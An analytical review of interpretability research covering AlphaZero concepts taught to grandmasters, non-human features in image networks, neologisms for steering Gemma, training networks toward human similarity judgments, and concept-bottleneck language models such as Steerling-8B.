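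Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction in activation space, with as few non-zero weights as possible, along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. For example, suppose two neurons have activations of (2, 1) and then (3, 1) in the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (1, 2) in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0) gives scores of 2 and 3 for the preferred line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one, so it may represent something that the preferred line increases. Other positions where the same direction separates good lines from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

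Most directions found this way were not useful for teaching. Schut and colleagues tested each concept on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept the concept only if that version mostly failed to find the right moves in its example positions but could learn to find them by training on some of the examples. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could reproduce the direction as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games could. Less than 2% survived both filters. The rejected directions include known concepts and some that apply to a single position, and may also include ideas that nobody could learn.

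Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
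|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then brought it back to the central square. Because of that weakness, White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and two out of four after studying the solutions.

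The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. That much variation implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they suggest, though it still looks larger than chance would usually produce.

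A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group. After seeing a dozen counterintuitive solutions, a grandmaster might look harder for counterintuitive moves without having learned the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They did have a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from a concept's own examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A group of strong players who studied random positions would provide the same check for people.

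The study is still the best evidence that people could learn some unnamed features. It also shows how hard these features can be to name. Schut and colleagues describe one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

### How a human vocabulary can hide features

Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which impose human priors on explanations hide features that the model finds predictive. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

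1. Networks use some features that no human concept covers.
2. If a method describes a network only in human concepts, the network goes on using those features but the description leaves them out.
3. Those features affect the behaviour that the description is meant to explain.

If all three are true, the description hides part of the reason for the behaviour.

The experiments support the first and third premises. Invisible patterns alone were enough to classify many normal photographs, and AlphaZero chose strong moves for reasons that world champions had to study. The second premise is most obviously true of methods that search a finished network for a list of concepts, because searching doesn't change the network.

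The experiment with relabelled photographs shows that networks learn patterns invisible to people even when visible ones are available. It does not show how much an ordinary classifier depends on each kind, so a description in human concepts might leave out a tenth of what matters or nine tenths.

### Whether networks learn the same concepts as people

The natural abstraction hypothesis challenges the first premise. According to Wentworth, who proposed it, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away. A gas contains a vast number of molecules, but a gauge on the container responds to the pressure and not to where each molecule is. If X is the detailed state, f(X) the summary and Y something far away, a good summary satisfies

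Y ⊥ X | f(X),

which means that the details give no further information about Y once the summary is known. A complete list of concepts meets the same condition for a bottleneck model's task. The hypothesis holds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones.

Chess provides some support. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it was never trained on human games or rewarded for playing like a human. Human players and AlphaZero seem to have found some of the same concepts because both learned the same game.

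What a system learns also depends on what it can observe. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first would learn "blue". A defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that this is no counterexample, because the second system never received the information. But that reply limits how far the hypothesis applies to image networks. They receive exact pixel values from still photographs, while people see moving scenes and miss tiny differences in brightness, so networks and people could arrive at different summaries.

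Even if networks learn every human concept, they may learn others too. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are natural, but the argument needs only a few features that aren't human. AlphaZero appears to have learned both human and non-human concepts. Schut and colleagues measured how many independent directions its activations covered at one late layer, and found 8,269 for its own games and 7,857 for human games. These figures compare the positions that arise rather than the concepts behind the moves, because a human game can reach a position that illustrates an idea neither player knows. The difference of about 5% therefore doesn't measure how much of what AlphaZero learned is unfamiliar to humans.

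Networks' concepts may become more human-like as the networks become more capable, but only up to a point. According to evhub (2019) in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah thinks that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat larger ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the proper ones. Better models then have clearer concepts, and InceptionV1, for example, is easier to interpret than the older image network AlexNet. Olah expects this to continue until about human level, after which models would move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". evhub stresses that this is an interpretation of Olah's views.

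There is some evidence for the improvement with size, such as the car neurons that became more specific in Cammarata's larger models. There is less evidence for the later decline. AlphaZero plays chess far above human level, yet researchers can still find many human concepts in it. Its unfamiliar concepts seem to add to the familiar ones rather than replace them. Even so, a few unfamiliar concepts could make a model's most important decisions hard to explain.

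### The view that unnamed features are artefacts

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that non-robust features are not random noise, because they help classify new photographs. But a useful pattern can still be an artefact, something the processing has added. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but its bright discs were never in the scene. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps, the sum overshoots beside the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal.

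Even if an unnamed feature is an artefact, like a lens flare, it still affects the answers of a classifier that uses it. Leaving such features out of a vocabulary therefore doesn't help someone who wants to explain a bird classifier, though it may help someone who wants to learn about birds. ProtoPNet, for example, relied on compression artefacts, and an explanation in terms of heads and wings did not reveal them. So the argument's third premise would still be true even if every unnamed feature were an artefact.

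Buckner also warns against treating a feature as an artefact just because people cannot perceive it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may look vivid to another bird. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar question about the category "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue after it. People find "green" more natural, and W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had given them a sense of similarity useful to their ancestors. As Buckner points out, that is a reason to trust familiar categories, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar ones are useless, since human ancestors never had to solve problems such as predicting how proteins fold.

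One test Buckner suggests is to look for the same feature with several methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear with the others. The five architectures that learned from the relabelled photographs partly pass this test, but they all learned from the same photographs, so each could have learned an artefact of the cameras or the file format. The patterns in metamers do worse, because other networks often fail to recognise them.

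Another test is whether changing the feature changes anything else. If scientists could make a protein fold differently by altering a pattern that a network had found, the pattern would probably not be an artefact. This test is hard to apply to photographs, because editing a photograph doesn't change the animal in it, even when the edit removes a real feature such as the tail. Buckner concedes that requiring this kind of control may be too strict for some sciences.

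### Whether a strict bottleneck keeps them out

The second premise is not true of every method. If a bottleneck model passes on only hard scores, and its label predictor learned from true concepts, an unnamed feature cannot reach the label predictor directly. This design usually lowers accuracy, especially when the concept list is incomplete.

Such a model faithfully explains how the scores led to the answer, but not where the scores came from. The concept predictor that produces them is still an ordinary network. If a pattern that people can't see helps it detect black wings, training will encourage it to use that pattern. Users then learn that the model chose "crow" because of a black wing, without learning that the "black wing" score depended on that pattern.

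The model's reason for a score may matter less when a user can check the score against the photograph, as when the wing is plainly black. The reason becomes important when nobody is checking, or when new photographs lack the hidden pattern. In a strict bottleneck, unnamed features can affect the answer only by changing a named score, which limits what they can do but doesn't remove them from the model.

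### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that machines misunderstand. They accept that existing words could probably describe any concept, but the description might be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat".

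A new word can also discourage readers from assuming they already understand a concept. OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a separate label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind readers that the neuron's concept probably differs from their own in ways they have yet to discover.

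Researchers can teach a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and giving it an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent a word. They then train only this embedding, using prompts that contain the word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

Researchers have tested new words with Google's Gemma model. With a word for keeping to a requested length, Gemma gave many more answers of 400 to 1,000 words. The unmodified model had never given one that was long enough. Another word, for diversity, was tested in a guessing game with the numbers 1 to 9. Gemma usually guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 0.69. With the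 new word, Gemma's guesses became much more varied.

Length and diversity are human concepts, so these experiments taught the model something people already understood. Only one experiment tried to teach people a concept from the model. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word for the kind it rated highly. With the new word in place of "good", answers to requests for "extremely good" responses scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. The high-scoring style was effusive, while the low-scoring answers included refusals. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but they can describe it in ordinary English, so the experiment doesn't show that they needed a new word.

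Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. For seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, they measured how far a new word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples:

(score with the word − normal score) ÷ (score of the examples − normal score).

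The average was 92%. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, had a second model summarise its replies as an instruction, and used that instruction in place of the word. The instructions averaged 83%, although nobody had trained the model to describe the words.

An instruction can have the right effect without having the same meaning. The instruction for wrong answers told the model, among other things, to reply with random words or characters. It scored 127%, more than the training examples, but possibly only because random characters make very wrong answers.

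The model's own synonyms were sometimes stranger. One that it suggested for a word meaning single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on Gemini, another Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. English speakers wouldn't expect "lack" to have this effect, so a familiar word doesn't necessarily mean the same thing to a model as it does to a person.

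One concept in the study came closer than the others to being specific to machines. It covered answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property people can't easily judge by reading. Prompts containing the new word produced such answers 66.7% of the time, compared with 28.1% for prompts containing five examples instead. The word let people request the property, though they still couldn't recognise it themselves.

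*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) tried the method on a different model, Mistral 7B. A new word for short answers moved the model 95.5% of the way to the training examples, about as far as a plain English instruction did (94.8%). For answers suited to children, the new word moved it 69.2% of the way and the instruction 85.7%. Using both new words together reduced the figure for the children's style to 23.4%, which suggests that new words may not combine as easily as "house" and "boat".

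A plain instruction works well for these concepts because English already has words for them. The proposal would be most valuable for concepts that English cannot express briefly, but the evidence is weakest for those concepts. None of these experiments measured whether a new word helped people understand a machine's concept. The grandmasters did seem to learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but from examples, without any words.

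## What training toward human categories changes

New words might help people learn a machine's concepts. Researchers can also work in the other direction, by training a network so that its categories move closer to people's. The argument for doing this combines three claims:

- Training on human categories changes what a network computes, and not just what people call its parts.
- The change makes the network's categories more like people's.
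- As a result, the network copes better with new situations or is easier to correct.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network could become more like people without working any better, or could work better only because it had received extra training. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models give the argument some support, since they made fewer errors than a standard network when the backgrounds of bird photographs changed. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They retrained image networks on people's judgments of which things are alike, without using concept labels.

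### Which things belong together

Most people would pick the fern as the odd one out from a lizard, a dog and a fern, but a network might not. One classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied placed lizards close to some plants and fruits in its activation space because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

The human judgments came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects. In almost every setting the researchers tried, training a network directly on these choices made it worse at learning to classify other photographs. They therefore used a second network, SigLIP, as a teacher.

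They first learned a linear transformation of SigLIP's output, x′ = Wx + b, that made its similarities fit the human choices. SigLIP's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and people's disagreements with each other limit any model to about 66.7%. The researchers then drew 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs and had the transformed teacher compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ of each pair. The probability that a pair is the most alike is

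pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all three pairs).

If the lizard and the dog have a similarity of 3 and the other two pairs each have a similarity of 1, that first pair gets a probability of 79%. Other networks, called students, learned to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students against new choices from 473 people. The table shows how often each network agreed with the majority when the three photographs came from three different categories. It also includes two comparisons. In one, the researchers left the network's weights alone and learned only a linear transformation of its output. In the other, they retrained the network in the same way but with an untransformed teacher, so the retraining used no human similarity judgments.

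| Network | Original | Linear transformation only | Retrained without human judgments | Retrained with human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (image classifier) | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa (writes captions) | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

Retraining with the human judgments made the networks agree with people 12 to 19 percentage points more often than retraining without them did. The final agreement rates are also above the 61.9% at which individual participants agreed with the majority of the others. This doesn't mean the networks are more humanlike than people, because a model that predicts the majority well can agree with it more often than a typical person does.

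Whether the training changed what a network computes depends on the network. For SigLIP and CapPa, transforming the output worked about as well as retraining. The information needed to group things as people do was already in both networks' activations, and the human judgments mainly changed how much each part of it counted. Transforming the output did little for the ViT-B classifier, but retraining improved it greatly, so retraining seems to have changed what that network computes.

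The retrained networks also tended to be less sure which photograph was the odd one out when people took longer to answer, a resemblance that the researchers had not trained directly. For photographs from three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from below 0.2 before retraining to between about 0.4 and 0.5 afterward.

In another test, the researchers took the 200 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single category, on which the two retrained versions of ViT-B differed most in their similarity scores. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the contents were, ignoring colour and style. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the version trained on human judgments and at −0.12 with those from the other version, which seemed to depend on superficial differences such as whether a photograph was in colour or black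 and white. Choosing the pairs this way exaggerates the typical gap between the versions, but all 49 people agreed more, on average, with the version trained on human judgments.

### How much of the improvement is due to people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the retrained networks were more useful by training a linear classifier on each network's output with only one labelled photograph per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On photographs of pets, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. The networks also did better on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

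These comparisons are between networks before and after retraining, so they include everything the students learned from the teacher. SigLIP is a strong network trained on a huge collection of pictures and text, and copying it could help a weaker network even without human similarity judgments. With one labelled photograph per class, the version retrained without those judgments had most of the improvement. Adding them raised accuracy further in 80 of 110 combinations, a small but statistically significant advantage.

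So the human judgments account for most of the gain in resemblance to people for three of the four networks in the table, but for only a small part of the gain in one-shot accuracy. They may matter more on BREEDS, where even the teacher improved after retraining on its own transformed similarities. The researchers take this as a hint that the human judgments helped, but it is only a hint because they report results without those judgments for one-shot accuracy and not for BREEDS.

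Comparison with the untransformed teacher doesn't isolate the effect of human judgments, because that teacher also lacks the transformation, which may have helped by making the groups of photographs more distinct. A stricter control would fit the same kind of transformation to the same number of odd-one-out choices made by another network. If students of that teacher improved just as much, the benefit would come from the extra training signal rather than its human content.

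A network can also become correctable without being trained to match its scores to human labels, as Espinosa Zarlenga's did without a concept loss. Verghese and colleagues found that even true corrections can do harm.

### Where to look

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) tried to make networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Their human data came mainly from ClickMe, a game in which players uncover the parts of a photograph that they think will help their partner, a neural network, recognise the object. The game provided maps of the important parts for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

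Fel and colleagues compared these maps with saliency maps from 84 networks. They divided each network's correlation with the human maps by the correlation between different groups of players, so a score of 100% means the network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. No ordinary network scored above 38%, and among the best classifiers, more accurate networks agreed less with people. The average of all the human maps, used as a single fixed map for every picture, mostly highlighted the centre. Only half of the networks agreed with people better than this fixed map did.

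Their training method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty for differences between the two kinds of map:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ ‖network's map − human map‖².

The sum runs over several versions of the maps, from sharp to blurred, because players' clicks are not precise to the pixel. Before comparing the two maps, the method puts them on the same scale and keeps only their above-average parts. A vision transformer trained this way went from 28.7% to 72.6% agreement with people, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%.

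Some of the rise in agreement was to be expected, because the researchers trained and tested the network with the same kind of saliency map. They therefore ran a separate experiment in which 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal. The pictures revealed between 1% and 100% of the important parts. As more of these parts became visible, the retrained transformer's accuracy improved much as people's did, although nobody had trained it to. This makes it less likely that the training changed only the network's saliency maps. But the researchers chose what to reveal using human maps from a similar game, so the test favoured a network that had learned to rely on those parts.

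The method did not make the transformer's attention more human. Fel and colleagues traced attention through the network's blocks and compared the result with the ClickMe maps. The correlation was 0.38 with the training and 0.393 without it. They conclude that the training changed how the network used information to reach a decision, but not where it attended. Whether a network seems to have become more human can therefore depend on how one measures where it "looks".

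It is also unclear how much of the accuracy gain comes from using human maps. A penalty on saliency maps could help by discouraging the network from using the background, even if the maps didn't come from people. The obvious control is to keep the penalty but pair each photograph with another photograph's map, or use the average map for all of them. Using the average map would show whether the gain depends on what people find important in a particular picture or only on the fact that objects are usually near the centre. Fel and colleagues ran neither control. They did check that two of their networks reached normal accuracy with the same training settings and no penalty, but they didn't check this for the transformer, which benefited most from the penalty.

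### The same answers for different reasons

A network that agrees with people about which things are alike may not use the features people use. ViT-L, the largest classifier in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, shows why. Before any retraining, it agreed with the majority of people 93.7% of the time on sets of three photographs in which two belonged to the same category, more often than individuals agreed with one another (89.2%). On sets from three different categories, it agreed only 35.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

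The first result is weak evidence of how the network organises its categories. ViT-L had learned to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart, which required it to keep photographs of one class together but not to place "lizard" closer to "dog" than to "fern". Retraining on human judgments barely changed its agreement with people on the easier sets, at 94.2%, but raised it to 68.6% on the harder sets. Two networks can therefore score almost the same on one test of similarity to human judgments and still organise their categories very differently.

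The harder test is better evidence, but it has a similar limit. One network could group lizards with dogs because both have eyes and legs, and another because photographers often photograph animals up close against blurred backgrounds. Both would choose the fern as the odd one out. To tell the networks apart, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by putting the fern in front of a blurred background. Agreement on ordinary photographs also may not extend to other images. Networks assign Feather and colleagues' metamers to the right class, although people see only noise.

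Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that people's judgments vary and contain mistakes, so perfect agreement between a network and people may not be desirable. For example, birders and other people may disagree about which two birds look most alike, and a network for identifying species should probably match the birders' judgments.

### Concept layers in language models

Similarity training leaves a network's individual features without names. Adding a concept layer gives some of them names during training. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) adds such a layer to models that classify or generate text, with neurons that are each trained to represent a specific concept. The method works on collections of more than 500,000 texts and, unlike an earlier design for text, does not need GPT-4 to label the concepts.

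A text classifier with a strict bottleneck computes its whole answer from the named concepts, with the same risk of leakage as in image models. A strict bottleneck is much harder to build into a model that writes text, because no practical list of concepts covers everything that influences word choice. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that combines about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learns without labels, and a remainder for everything else.

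The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains how this works. Just before the model chooses a word, it has a list of activations h, which it splits into

h = k + u + r.

Here k is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by that concept's strength, u is the same sum for the discovered concepts, and r is the remainder. A word's score is a linear function of h, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder.

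This split alone does not restrict the model. Since r is defined as what is left over, the three parts always add up to the original activations, and one could split any network's activations this way. Any change in what the model computes has to come from training. Guide Labs randomly removes r during training, which encourages the model to store useful information in the concepts. To limit leakage, Guide Labs also sometimes replaces the predicted strengths of the named concepts with their true labels.

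The labels apply to whole passages, so they do not show which word expresses a concept. If kₜ is the predicted probability of the concept at word t, training compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With probabilities of 0.5 at two words and zero elsewhere, this gives 0.75.

The named concepts are human only in a loose sense. A language model wrote the labels, and another trained model applied them to more than a trillion tokens. Guide Labs showed people the words most characteristic of 100 of the concepts. In 55% of the responses, people said the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent. When people rated labels without knowing their source, they gave the language model's labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50. So the language model's labels are good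 when there is a recognisable concept to label, but some of the named concepts may not correspond to any category that people have.

### How much the named concepts carry

Guide Labs reports that concepts supply more than 84% of the contributions to Steerling's word scores. This figure combines named and discovered concepts, so we can't tell from it how much the named ones contribute. There are about three times as many discovered concepts as named ones, and they could supply most of that share.

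The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative:

(|named| + |discovered|) ÷ (|named| + |discovered| + |remainder|).

Suppose the named concepts add 5 to a word's score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1. The measure gives 10/11, or 91%, although the concepts cancel out and the remainder alone determines the score. A better test is to delete the remainder. This had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks, which is good evidence that the model relies mostly on the concepts for those tasks. Deleting the discovered concepts as well would show how well the model could perform with the named ones alone.

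Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some discovered concepts that are familiar, including one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. Nobody gave the model labels for these. Ordinary training on text can therefore produce recognisable features, so finding one doesn't prove that human supervision put it there.

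Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and concluded that the layer reduces performance slightly, by an amount that does not grow as models get larger. If so, a model can include human concepts with little loss of performance, but that doesn't mean the concepts improve it. The full-sized model, Steerling, scored within about 10% of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ from Steerling in their data and design, so its results can't be attributed to the concepts. Training the same model with the labels shuffled among passages could isolate the effect of the concepts' meaning.

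### Adding a concept and taking one away

Changing the list of concepts and training again is a more direct way to find out what a concept does. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a list lacks a concept that would make sense of the others. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distance from the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But a diver who descends gets closer to both, which the person can't explain without the concept of depth.

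To detect such cases, they compare the directions of two named concepts with those of features found by a sparse autoencoder. Let Z be the similarity between the two named directions, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unnamed one. The three are in conflict if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂).

If the two distances have a similarity of −0.4, and their similarities to depth are −0.6 and −0.5, the product of the last two is +0.30, which has the opposite sign to −0.4. The similarities give more weight to directions that affect the model's answer. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, this weighted measure distinguished the two, while an ordinary geometric comparison did not.

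In tests on language and images, adding the missing concept to a bottleneck model also changed the directions of the concepts already on the list. This supports the claim that human labels change what a model computes, but only for the part that reads concepts from an existing network's activations. The new label does not alter the network itself. The researchers also trained the concepts and the final answer jointly, so the old concepts may have been carrying information about the missing one. If so, adding the missing concept would make this leakage unnecessary and shift the old concepts' directions.

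Steerling's users can suppress a concept without retraining the model. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs identifies the concepts behind a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppresses them while the model writes. Subtracting a concept's entire contribution would also raise the score of every word whose score the concept had lowered. When Guide Labs did this with a concept for publishing, words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company's method therefore lowers only the scores that the concept had raised.

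Suppressing a concept can be a useful repair, but it is a limited way to find a fault, because the model's other concepts and its remainder are unchanged and may contain the same information. Removing the label and retraining would test whether the model would learn the concept without the label. If a model retrained without the label "explosives" still developed a discovered concept for them, the label had mostly named something the model would have learned anyway. If it developed no such concept and wrote differently about explosives, the label had changed what the model computes.
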